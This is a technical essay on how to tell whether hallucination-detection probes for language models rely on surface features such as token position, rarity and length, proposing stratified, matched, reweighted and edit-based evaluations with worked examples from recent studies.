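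Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which supply the answers. As a control, they measured how similar each answer's wording is to that of the reference answer. This similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They flag any method that does not beat the control by more than 0.05 as possibly exploiting the benchmark's construction.

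The control is weaker evidence than it seems because it uses the reference answer. Comparing "1974" with a reference of "1968" checks the date. A score of 0.98 shows that comparing words with the reference is enough to grade HaluEval's answers, but not that an answer's wording predicts its label without the reference. A probe can also reach a similar AUROC using different evidence, as the second row of the table of invented outcomes illustrates.

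The same study has more convincing evidence from its own probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between hidden states at several layers. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers but only 0.62 with answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. Surface features may not explain the whole drop, because a model is likely to assign high probability to its own mistakes, which could make them harder to detect. Running a surface-only detector on both sets of answers would help separate the two explanations.

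The size of the drop is uncertain too. Different tables in the preprint give DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64. The control's score on HaluBench, one of the two benchmarks without supplied answers, is 0.77 in a table but about 0.50 in a figure. DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench, so it beat the control whichever score is correct.

These problems bear on the strong probe results in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using 400 items from each. Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval and on a synthetic set of simple facts, 0.92 to 0.96 on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA. Methods that sample several answers and measure their disagreement never exceeded 0.541.

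The paper includes no text-only baseline, not even answer length. The benchmarks supplied every answer, so the probes may have learned differences in how the true and false answers were written. The weak results for sampling methods are not evidence against this, because those methods generate their samples from the prompt alone and never use the supplied answer. When a true and a false answer share a prompt, a sampling method has the same input for both and can only guess which is true, as Aiersilan acknowledges.

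Another result in the paper suggests that simple cues can distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones fairly well on HaluEval. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of each answer spreads its attention over the preceding text. In the model's first block, this spread alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Attention in the first block depends only on the tokens in the text and their positions, because no earlier block has processed them. Some of the signal may come from answers repeating words from the supplied background passage, which would be evidence about truth. Length and punctuation could also contribute.

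Another problem is that the synthetic set's 400 statements are built from only 78 facts, such as the capital of France. One true and one false statement per fact makes 156 statements, so many must recur, at least in slightly different wording. The paper splits the items at random within each class, not by fact, so most facts in the test set also occur in the training set. A detector could therefore do well by memorizing which statements were true.

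The TruthfulQA result may be fragile too. Aiersilan's linear probe reached 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B, but a similar probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.656 on the same model and benchmark. The studies differ in how they chose answers and layers. Aiersilan reports the layer with the highest test score, and each test set has only about 80 items, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Predicting surface features from the hidden state

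Researchers can also test whether the probed layer contains surface features. They train linear regressions to predict position and log frequency from the hidden state, and a classifier to predict entity type. These will probably succeed to some extent, because choosing the next word requires a model to keep track of the kind of word it has just written.

Predicting a surface feature from the hidden state does not show that the hallucination probe uses that feature. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, the token's position and a measure of evidence about the fact. A regression would recover position perfectly, but a probe with weights (0, 1) gives position zero weight, so changing position alone would not change its score. Aiersilan makes a similar point about what a language model uses, describing probes as revealing information that is "present, but not necessarily used".

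We learn more when linear regression fails to predict the feature from the hidden state, because this limits how strongly the probe's score can correlate with the feature. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of hidden-state values that correlates most strongly with the feature. The probe's w · h is also a weighted sum of those values, so its correlation with the feature cannot be stronger. If a well-fitted regression explains only 4% of the variance in log frequency, the correlation between w · h and log frequency is at most 0.2. This limit applies to token scores but not to the maximum score over a span, which also depends on the span's length.

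When the regression succeeds, the next step is to correlate the probe's score with the feature, separately among true spans and among false ones. A perfect detector gives every span in a group the same score, so its score can correlate with the feature across all spans but not within either group. A strong correlation among true spans would suggest that the probe scores some of them higher because of the feature or something that varies with it.

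### The missing baseline for long answers

None of the studies described here reports how well surface features alone predict entity labels like those on LongFact. Obeso and colleagues compare their probe with baselines that measure the model's uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't show how well position, length, frequency and type would predict the labels when combined.

Figures from earlier sections give rough AUROC estimates of 0.59 for position, 0.66 for the subject's rarity and 0.53 for word type. Span length would reach 0.58 if 20% of hallucinated spans and 5% of correct ones were long and all the others were equally short. Treating these four features as independent gives a combined AUROC of about 0.70, close to token entropy's 0.71. If the probe used all of this surface evidence, its remaining evidence alone would still give an AUROC of about 0.84.

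The real baseline could be lower because the features overlap, or higher because they interact or because the labels are biased against obscure names. The figures also come from different models and tasks. If position predicted errors on LongFact as well as it did in the image captions of Chen and colleagues, where its AUROC was 0.80, the probe's other evidence would have an AUROC of only 0.77. Computing the real baseline would require only the labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues released and word counts from an open corpus.

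## Comparing true and false spans that match on surface features

Comparing true and false spans that have the same surface features tests a particular probe more directly than a surface-only baseline does.

### Which pairs a pooled AUROC counts

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 early entities, of which 10% are false, and 1,000 late entities, of which 40% are false. Together they include 500 false and 1,500 true entities, which form 750,000 pairs of one false and one true entity.

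| False entity | True entity | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | early | 360,000 | 48% |
| early | late | 60,000 | 8% |
| early | early | 90,000 | 12% |
| late | late | 240,000 | 32% |

A detector that scores every late entity 1 and every early entity 0 ranks 360,000 pairs correctly and 60,000 wrongly, and ties on the other 330,000. Its AUROC is (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000 = 0.70 overall but 0.50 within each half, as in the earlier example of obscure and famous people. Its whole advantage over chance comes from the 56% of pairs that contain one early and one late entity.

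For any detector on these entities,

pooled AUROC = 0.44 × AUROC within halves + 0.56 × AUROC across halves.

A high pooled AUROC therefore guarantees a minimum AUROC within the halves. If a probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.87 here and ranked every crossing pair correctly, its AUROC within the halves would still be (0.87 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.70. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the bands get narrower. With ten equally large bands, only about a tenth of the pairs share a band, so the pooled figure barely constrains the AUROC within bands, and researchers have to compute it directly.

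### Averaging over bands

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on early entities and 0.75 on late ones. The plain average is 0.83. Weighting each half by its number of true-false pairs gives 0.79, and weighting by its number of false entities gives 0.78. The last average has the most useful meaning because it is the chance that a random false entity scores higher than a random true one from the same half. Researchers should also publish the separate values, because any average hides the probe's weaker performance on late entities.

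Narrow bands contain few false spans, which makes their AUROCs uncertain. For a band with n false and m true spans, a common approximation to the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random false spans both outrank the same true span, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one false span outranks two random true ones. For an AUROC of 0.75, this gives the following intervals.

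| False spans | True spans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

Going from 400 to 900 true spans changes almost nothing, because the 100 false spans set the limit.

The formula treats spans as independent, so its intervals are usually too narrow. Resampling whole prompts corrects for this but fails in very small bands. If only three prompts contribute false spans to a band, about 5% of the resamples contain no false spans, so their AUROC is undefined. If the probe ranks a very small band perfectly, every usable resample gives an AUROC of 1.0 and the interval has zero width. Merging such bands with their neighbours is better.

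To compare two detectors, researchers should score both on the same resamples. Gabriel and Wang (2026) did this in *The First Token Knows* for two measures of uncertainty, using 1,000 short questions per model. A lead of 0.028 disappeared in 0.8% of resamples, while a lead of 0.013 disappeared in 8.2%. In a band with a tenth as many questions, researchers could only detect gaps about three times as large.

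### Matching on several features at once

Three position bands, three frequency bands, four entity types and two length bands make 72 combinations. With 500 false entities, each combination would have about seven on average, and many would have none.

Researchers can instead match spans on a single number, the estimated chance that a span is false. A surface-only detector computes this estimate from all the features. Suppose early rare names and late common names are both false 20% of the time. In a group made up of these two kinds of name, a detector that only distinguishes the kinds has an AUROC of 0.5. This method works only if the estimates are accurate, including for combinations of features, and the detector should be trained on other answers.

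If the matching worked, the standardised mean difference for each feature should be near zero. This is the difference between the feature's averages in false and true spans, divided by its standard deviation. The surface-only detector should also have an AUROC of about 0.5 on the matched spans.

In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of check on a hallucination detector for models that describe images. Attention heads are the parts of a model that weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The detector measures how each head divides its attention among the image, the instructions and the model's own output, and compares this with the head's usual division on correct words. The detector might work simply because attention deviates more overall on hallucinated words, regardless of the pattern across heads. To test this, the team matched hallucinated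 and correct words on the total size of the deviation. The table gives AUROCs before and after matching.

| Model and task | Size only, before | Size only, after | Full pattern, before | Full pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no questions | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, captions | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, yes-or-no questions | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

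Matching on deviation size reduced the standardised mean difference from as high as 1.75 to 0.02 or less. The same procedure works for position or word frequency, which, unlike deviation size, are surface features.

Wang and colleagues also paired each hallucinated word with the nearest correct word in the same caption, using no correct word twice. Pairing within one text is a strong control. In a biography, for example, both names in a pair would belong to the same subject, so the subject's obscurity could not explain why the probe ranked one higher. The team used these pairs to show that the attention pattern recurs in independent halves of the data, not to compute the detector's AUROC, which was 0.93 to 0.97 on unmatched words in their main caption benchmark. An AUROC for position-matched pairs would be useful because position strongly predicted errors in the captions of Chen and colleagues.

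### What detectors achieve within bands

For long answers, Obeso and colleagues published a breakdown by only one surface feature, entity type. They ran an automatic tagger over Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++ and computed an AUROC for each entity type with at least 200 examples, such as dates, people and organisations. The linear probe and the variant with extra weight matrices each performed about equally well across types.

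Differences in error rate between dates and people therefore cannot account for the linear probe's pooled AUROC of 0.87 on those answers. That explanation was already unlikely, because word type only weakly predicts errors among names and numbers. The paper does not break down results by position or frequency. The smallest types also have too few spans to rule out real differences between types. With 50 false spans among 200, an AUROC of 0.87 has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.94.

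Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) report results by length for a different task in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. They studied assistants that call software tools, for instance to book a flight. They counted a call as hallucinated if it used the wrong tool or filled in a detail the user had never given, even a plausible one. Their detector, the Latent Critic, adds small trained weight matrices that run alongside the language model. When they sorted 303 calls into four equal groups by length, the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group.

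In the longest tenth, which has only 31 calls, the AUROC fell to 0.865, with a margin of 0.080. If that margin is one standard deviation, as elsewhere in the paper, the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 1, so the fall may be due to chance. Length was also only a weak predictor of hallucination. The share of hallucinated calls rises from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest, and a detector using only the length group would have an AUROC of about 0.59. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh do not break down the results of their ordinary linear probe, which had an overall AUROC of 0.78 and is closer to the probes discussed here.

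For one benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, Wang and colleagues made the model give both answers to every question, so that one was always false. To hold the answer word fixed, they trained and tested their detector separately on the "Yes" answers and the "No" answers. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98 across six models. A detector given only the answer word scored exactly 0.50 on the full set, so the word by itself could not have inflated the original result. The control does not hold the object in the question fixed, and some objects may be absent from the images more often than others.

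Training a new detector inside each group shows that the attention patterns contain other evidence, but not that the original detector used it. To learn what an existing probe relies on, researchers have to keep its weights fixed and restrict only the spans they test it on.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested probes on steps at similar positions. Their probes identify the kind of step a model is taking in a mathematical solution, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, but do not detect errors. Position alone predicted the kind of step with an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75. Tested without retraining in five bands of relative position, the probes scored between 0.92 and 0.97, about as high as the 0.94 for Qwen3-8B over all positions.

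Researchers could run the same test on a hallucination probe by changing only the labels. The banded and overall figures may not be directly comparable, because a kind of step that never occurs in a band drops out of that band's average. When the team restricted another test to spans made up of 50% to 75% digits and mathematical notation, only five of the eight kinds of step remained.

### What a partial correlation measures

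Partial correlation is a quicker check than stratifying, but it can easily be used to test a different question. Gabriel and Wang measured a model's confidence in the first token of a short answer. Confidence fell as answers got longer, with correlations of −0.11 to −0.25 across three models and two sets of questions. Because wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, some correlation would appear even if length had no effect on confidence, so they controlled for correctness.

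With s for the score, l for length and c for correctness, the partial correlation is

(r_sl − r_sc × r_lc) / √[(1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)].

For Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the raw correlation between confidence and length was −0.16. The reported partial correlation, which controls for correctness, was −0.02. The formula would give that value if confidence correlated with correctness at 0.6 and length with correctness at −0.24. On TriviaQA, the partial correlation was still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, so confidence there depends somewhat on length, or on something correlated with it, among equally correct answers.

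This calculation holds correctness fixed and lets length vary, so it can detect a score that follows length regardless of correctness. It doesn't measure how well the score separates right from wrong answers of the same length. That requires the AUROC within length bands, or the partial correlation between score and correctness with length held fixed. Both calculations would be useful for a probe on long answers, and position or log frequency could replace length.

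### Rare true names and common false ones

The most informative spans in the invented biography were a rare true name, Eulalia Quispehuamán, and a common false one, David Wilson. For position, the equivalents are late true spans and early false ones. Researchers can use the threshold chosen for the whole test set and report how many rare true spans and late true spans the probe flags, and how many common false spans and early false spans it catches.

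Jeong and colleagues ran this kind of test on wording. They chose steps containing vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, where probes that had learned only the typical vocabulary would do badly. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The table compares three invented detectors on the example with early and late entities to show how much such pairs can reveal. The first detector uses only position. The second optimally combines position with independent evidence that has an AUROC of 0.82 by itself. The third ignores position but has slightly better evidence than the second.

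| Detector | False late, true early | Same half | False early, true late | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Position and evidence | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Better evidence only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The last two detectors have the same pooled AUROC but very different AUROCs on pairs where an early entity is false and a late one is true. These pairs make up only 8% of the total, so they barely affect the pooled figure. A useful probe can still score just below 0.5 on them, because a late entity's higher base rate of error often outweighs the probe's moderately strong evidence about the individual fact.

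A probe's reliance on rarity does matter to users, however, because it concentrates false alarms on rare names. Suppose a tenth of all true names are rare, and a probe flags 6% of the common true names and 46% of the rare ones. Its overall false positive rate is 10%, which looks acceptable. Someone reading about a famous chemist would see few false alarms, but someone reading about an obscure chemist, whose colleagues and home town are also obscure, could find nearly half of the correct names flagged.

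These names are also the hardest to check. A search for Eulalia Quispehuamán may find nothing, and a careful editor might then delete a true statement. Names that are ordinary in Peru can be rare in a mostly English corpus, so this error could affect people from some countries more than others.

A system that acts on the probe automatically can lose correct answers without anyone noticing. Obeso and colleagues used the version of their probe with extra weight matrices to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and replace the answer with an admission of ignorance whenever a token scored above 0.5. The model attempted 19.1% of questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

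The team considers this loss too large for practical use but does not report whether the lost correct answers were mostly about rare names. If they were, the system would be withholding the obscure facts that the model got right.

Measuring false alarms on rare true names requires hand-checked labels, because automatic labeling marks some true but poorly documented names as hallucinated. The names that remain in the rare true group are better documented, and the probe may flag them less often than the mislabeled ones.

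### Objections to stratifying and matching

Holding a feature fixed can discard useful information. The detector that combines position and evidence has an AUROC of 0.86 overall and 0.82 within halves, and the difference is a real benefit when the detector is used on answers with the same pattern of errors. The within-half figure measures how well a probe distinguishes facts that share a base rate. It does not correct the overall figure, so both belong in an evaluation.

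The loss is more serious if the matched feature is a sign of the model's uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues matched words on the size of the attention deviation, the full detector's AUROC for LLaVA fell from 0.97 to 0.92 on yes-or-no questions. Some of that drop may have come from removing good evidence, since a larger deviation could well reflect a real conflict with the image. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to match spans on the model's token probabilities when testing for reliance on surface features.

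Bands can also be too wide, so that the feature still varies inside them. Suppose the 1,000 late entities in the example consist of 500 with a 30% error rate followed by 500 with a 50% error rate. A detector that uses only position would then have an AUROC of 0.60 within the late half. The longest group in the tool-calling study has a similar weakness, since it runs from 174 to 854 characters. Running the surface-only detector inside every band tests for this problem. If the detector beats chance there, the bands are too wide or leave out a feature that matters.

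Matching also changes which spans the probe is tested on. Pairing each false entity in the example with a true one from the same half keeps 1,000 of the 2,000 entities and raises the share of true entities that are late from 40% to 80%. If a probe flags 5% of early true entities and 20% of late ones, its false positive rate is 11% on the original set and 17% on the matched set, even though the probe is the same. Pairing within answers also drops every answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong. Researchers should report how many spans they dropped and measure false positive rates on the original set.

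### Training on balanced data

If a probe relies on position or rarity, one remedy is to remove the relation between that feature and the label from the probe's training data. Using equal numbers of true and false spans isn't enough. If 500 of the 1,500 true entities were drawn at random, most of the true ones would still be early and most of the false ones late, so position alone would still have an AUROC of 0.70.

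Reweighting breaks the relation without throwing data away. A false span gets a weight equal to the overall share of false spans divided by the share in its band, and a true span gets the overall share of true spans divided by the share in its band. In the example, these are the weights:

| Entities | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, false | 100 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 250 |
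| Early, true | 900 | 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83 | 750 |
| Late, false | 400 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 250 |
| Late, true | 600 | 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 | 750 |

After weighting, a quarter of the entities in each half are false, so the probe can no longer lower its training loss by using position alone. To balance several features at once, researchers can replace the share in the band with the surface-only detector's estimate for the span. A false span that the detector gave a 1% chance of being false would then get a weight of 25, so it makes sense to cap the weights to keep a few unusual spans from dominating training.

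A probe may still respond to position after reweighting, sometimes for a good reason. If the part of the hidden state that carries evidence about a fact also drifts upwards through the answer, the probe can use position to subtract the drift, which makes the evidence clearer. Balancing position does not balance token rarity, though, and the probe may come to rely on rarity more.

A fair test compares the reweighted probe with an ordinary one on the same held-out answers. Because the weights are unequal, the 2,000 weighted entities carry only about as much information as 1,700 unweighted ones, so the ordinary probe should also be trained on a random 1,700. If reweighting works, the probe should flag fewer true spans late in an answer and catch more false ones early in it. The pooled AUROC may fall slightly, but the AUROC within bands should hold steady or rise. A fall within bands would mean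 that the probe has lost evidence about individual facts.

Researchers can make the difference easier to see by choosing test spans that reverse the pattern, so that 40% of the early entities and 10% of the late ones are false. The hypothetical detector that combines position and evidence would fall from 0.86 to 0.67 on this set, because it would still rate late entities as more likely to be false. A detector that used the same evidence without position would score 0.82 on both sets.

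## Moving or rewording text and scoring it again

To measure how much a probe relies on a span's position, researchers edit the surrounding text to move the span, run the language model on the edited version, and score the same span again with the probe. Matching true and false spans on position can show that a probe uses information other than position, but not how much it relies on position, because no span moves.

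### Why an edit can show dependence

Suppose a probe gives each span the log odds

s = a × position + b × evidence,

where "evidence" stands for whatever the hidden state contains about the fact itself. If late claims are more often false, the evidence of falsehood also tends to be stronger late in an answer, say by k per unit of position. Across ordinary answers, the score then rises with position at a rate of

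a + b × k.

Two different probes can have scores that rise with position at the same rate. If position is measured in hundreds of tokens and k is 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 per hundred tokens both for a probe that uses only position (a = 0.5, b = 0) and for one that ignores it (a = 0, b = 1). Moving a span 200 tokens towards the start without changing the fact lowers the position-only probe's score by 1.0 and leaves the other probe's score unchanged.

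Deleting earlier text also removes information the model was using, so Chen and colleagues paired deletion with replacement in their caption experiment.

### Seven detectors on image captions

The team had six small open vision-language models describe 5,000 photographs. A program compared the objects named in each caption with a list of what the photograph contains, and counted any object missing from the list as hallucinated. On average, 21% of the named objects were missing from the list. The team then scored the first mention of each object with seven detectors that need no training on labels.

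The table gives averages over the six models. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, against recall. A random detector's AUPRC equals the hallucination rate, which is 0.21 here.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the model found the word | 0.703 | 0.410 |
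| Entropy | How widely the model spread its probability | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly any part of the image predicts the word | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| Contextual Lens | The word's similarity to the closest part of the image | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| GLSim | Similarity to the prompt's last token and the most relevant parts of the image | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 0.813 | 0.504 |
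| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| Position alone | Tokens since the start of the caption | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Relative position | Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

Averaged across models, position alone has a higher AUROC than five of the seven detectors, although it uses neither the image nor the words. The best detector beats position by at most 0.006 for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and InstructBLIP, but by 0.04 to 0.08 for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

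Newer models do not consistently widen that lead, which is only 0.014 for Qwen3.5 and 0.020 for InternVL3.5. On a second collection of photographs, Objects365, position averages 0.660 and the best detector averages 0.714. The position baseline therefore has to be measured for each model and dataset.

### Deleting and replacing the earlier sentences

Chen and colleagues made both edits for objects in the fifth sentence of a caption or later. Each replacement sentence was about as long as the original and fits almost any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Only deletion moves the object much, so the share of the fall in score that comes from position is roughly

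(fall after deletion − fall after replacement) / fall after deletion.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, this share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence did not change because it uses only the image's hidden states, which the model computes before it writes the caption.

The high shares for SVAR and PAS make sense, because both add up attention weights. A word's attention weights over all the tokens it can attend to sum to 1, so a longer caption tends to take weight away from the image. If the image and prompt take up 600 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly, a word 20 tokens into the caption puts 20/620 (3%) of its attention on the earlier caption, and a word 100 tokens in puts 100/700 (14%) there. PAS would then rise steadily through every caption, whether or not the objects were real. Attention is uneven in practice, but the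 sums still include more caption tokens as the text grows.

The percentages are approximate because they assume that the effects of position and content add up, and because the replacement sentences still have some content, such as remarks about light and perspective. The dependence on position was weaker in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

The two uncertainty scores instead stayed level or rose after deletion, probably because an object is harder to predict without the sentences that led up to it. Trained probes can combine uncertainty with position. When the earlier text is cut, the change in position could lower such a probe's score while the higher uncertainty raises it, leaving little visible change.

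### Removing the image and changing the order

A detector of hallucinated objects should depend on the image. The team tested this by replacing the image with a plain grey one and keeping the original caption and labels. Without the original image, a detector cannot check whether an object was in it, so any performance above chance must come from the text.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS kept nearly all of their AUPRC. Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above chance, and the other three detectors fell to chance or below. The result depends on the model as well as the detector, since SVAR lost performance with Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS lost performance with InternVL2.

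The team also used the grey image to sort the errors, attributing an error to language habits if the model would still have written the hallucinated object without the photograph. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five detectors that use attention or hidden states beat the two uncertainty scores on these errors by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the remaining errors, the uncertainty scores did about as well as those detectors.

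In another test, the researchers asked the models to mention the smallest and least obvious objects first. Captions usually begin with large, obvious objects and end with small ones that are harder to recognise, which may be why position predicts hallucinations so well. With the order changed, hallucinations moved towards the start. The researchers compared only objects mentioned in both the old and the new caption of a photograph. An object's label depends on whether it is in the photograph, so the label stays the same when the object's position in the caption changes.

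With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance, and position did no better than the uncertainty scores. The drop was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. This failure could occur in practice, because a user could easily ask for small details first, for example in an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

### What the detectors add to position

Depending on position does not make a detector useless. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and then added the detectors' scores in groups, much like the combined detector used with a surface-only baseline. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

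| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.51 |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| Adding Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| Adding the two uncertainty scores | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS add only 0.02. Relative position alone reaches 0.56 for this model, so dividing position by caption length improves on absolute position more than adding both detectors does. The uncertainty scores are the weakest detectors overall for this model, but they add 0.05 because they respond to different errors. The gains depend on the order in which the groups are entered, since each gain measures only what a group adds to the earlier ones. SVAR and PAS add considerably more in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

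These results don't apply directly to trained probes on factual prose, partly because a model describing a photograph has the photograph as input, while a model writing a biography usually relies on what it learned in training. The same experimental design can still be used, because a probe can score any text that its language model reads.

### Cutting or replacing sentences in a factual answer

The last sentence of the botanist's biography is "She published her only monograph in 1974." Without the earlier sentences, "She" doesn't refer to anyone, so every version, including the one with the original context, should use "Edith Marlow" instead. Researchers can then score "1974" after the original sentences, after no sentences, and after neutral sentences with the same total number of tokens as the originals. They can also insert neutral sentences before an early span such as "London", which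 moves it later in the text without removing any information.

Log odds, taken before the sigmoid, are the best scale for measuring changes in the probe's score, because the sigmoid compresses differences near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is a change of 1.12 in log odds, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a change of only 0.41. The table shows how to interpret the average change for late spans.

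| After cutting | After replacing | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hardly changes | The probe depends on position |
| Falls | Falls equally | The probe depends on the content of the earlier sentences |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The probe depends on neither |
| Hardly changes | Rises | Position and lost context have opposite effects, which cancel after cutting |
| Rises | Rises equally | The span looks more doubtful without its context |

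A probe can depend on position and still rank facts well. If moving spans forward lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of spans at any one position does not change. Researchers can measure this ranking with a position-controlled evaluation, which places every sentence after the same neutral passage so that all spans are at nearly the same position.

Such an evaluation needs an intermediate step, because the neutral passage also removes context. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on the original answers. The AUROC falls to 0.85 when neutral text replaces the earlier sentences but every span keeps its original position, and to 0.80 when the neutral text also puts every span at the same position. Removing the context therefore lowers the AUROC by 0.02, and removing the differences in position lowers it by another 0.05.

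### Reordering the requested facts

If a prompt asks for several facts, researchers can change the order of the requests and let the model answer again. With five facts, five rotated orders put each fact in each position once. Unlike editing a finished answer, this produces text the model wrote itself.

Reversing the order also shows whether errors depend on the facts being asked about or on their position. In the five-question study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, a detector that used only position would have an AUROC of about 0.59. If the later questions were harder, the errors would move with them, and the same detector's AUROC would drop to 0.41 in the reversed order. If late positions caused the errors, it would stay at 0.59.

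Researchers can test a probe by changing the order of the facts and comparing its scores on those for which the model always gives the same answer. The truth of these answers is constant, so if their scores rise as they move later, the probe depends on position or on the growing context. These are probably high-confidence answers, whether right or wrong, so the result may not apply to guesses.

### Swapping a name or date

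The most direct test changes whether a span is true while keeping its surface features the same. In the botanist's biography, the false "1974" can be replaced with the correct "1968", since both are four-digit years that are common in ordinary text. For the false employer, David Wilson, the same test requires a true employer whose name is about as common and has the same number of tokens.

A probe that uses only position, length, word type and frequency would give the false version the higher score in about half of such pairs. With 100 independent pairs, the count would usually fall between 40 and 60 by chance. A probe that scores the false version higher in 80 of them must be using other information. The two years don't need to appear equally often with Edith Marlow's name, because how often each one does is evidence about which year is correct.

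There is a serious complication, which is that the model wrote one version and an editor wrote the other. A model usually finds its own words more probable, so a probe might detect only that the edited word is unexpected. The direction of the swap shows which it is:

| The model wrote | The editor inserts | If the probe detects falsehood | If it detects unexpected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true date | A false date | Score rises | Score rises |
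| A false date | The true date | Score falls | Score rises |
| A false date | Another false date | Little change | Score rises |

Replacing true dates with false ones is the easiest experiment because it requires no corrections, but both kinds of probe would pass it. Correcting the model's own errors is far more informative. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe did much better on supplied answers than on answers the model had written itself, so a good result on inserted errors may not carry over to errors the model makes itself.

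### Other ways an edit can mislead

An edit can introduce a contradiction. If an earlier sentence gives Marlow's age when her monograph appeared, changing the year contradicts that sentence, which may affect the probe's score. A swapped first name can also conflict with a later pronoun, though this affects only tokens after the name. Researchers should therefore choose facts that the answer mentions only once and score only the edited span.

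A neutral passage about how biographies are organised would look odd in the middle of a life story, and the probe's training data probably contained nothing like it. The probe's scores there may therefore be unreliable for reasons unrelated to position. Using several neutral passages would show whether the result depends on the wording.

Rewording text shows how much scores vary when a span's position barely changes. "Edith Marlow published her only monograph in 1974" and "Edith Marlow's only monograph appeared in 1974" state the same fact, with the date in almost the same place. If paraphrases like these change the log odds by 0.5 on average, a change of 0.4 after moving a single span is little evidence that position affects the score. A consistent shift of 0.4 across many spans would be meaningful, because random variation averages out.

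### Changing the question under the same answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a swap test on short answers to find out whether a probe's output depends on how the answer relates to the question or on the answer alone. They trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of twelve language models answering questions from four datasets.

They first blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". If this changed the probe's prediction, they called the case question-anchored, and if not, answer-anchored. Then, in questions the model had answered correctly, they replaced the subject with one from another question. If "South Carolina" becomes "Finland", for example, the answer "Columbia" becomes false, but its length, frequency and word type stay the same.

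The probe's verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. Replacing random words had a much smaller effect in both groups, so disrupting the text was not the main cause of the changes. In the question-anchored cases, the probe seems to use information about whether the answer fits the question, which surface features of the answer cannot provide.

Some difference between the groups is to be expected because both tests alter the same words, and because a case that scores near the threshold is likely to change classification in both. Comparing cases with similar initial scores would show how much of the difference remains.

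The answer-anchored cases are more worrying because the probe's output hardly changed when Luo and colleagues removed the question and had the model read only the answer. If the answer is just "Columbia", it can't be checked without the question, so the probe must be using something else, possibly rarity or length. But some answers are full sentences that mention South Carolina again, and those can be checked without the question.

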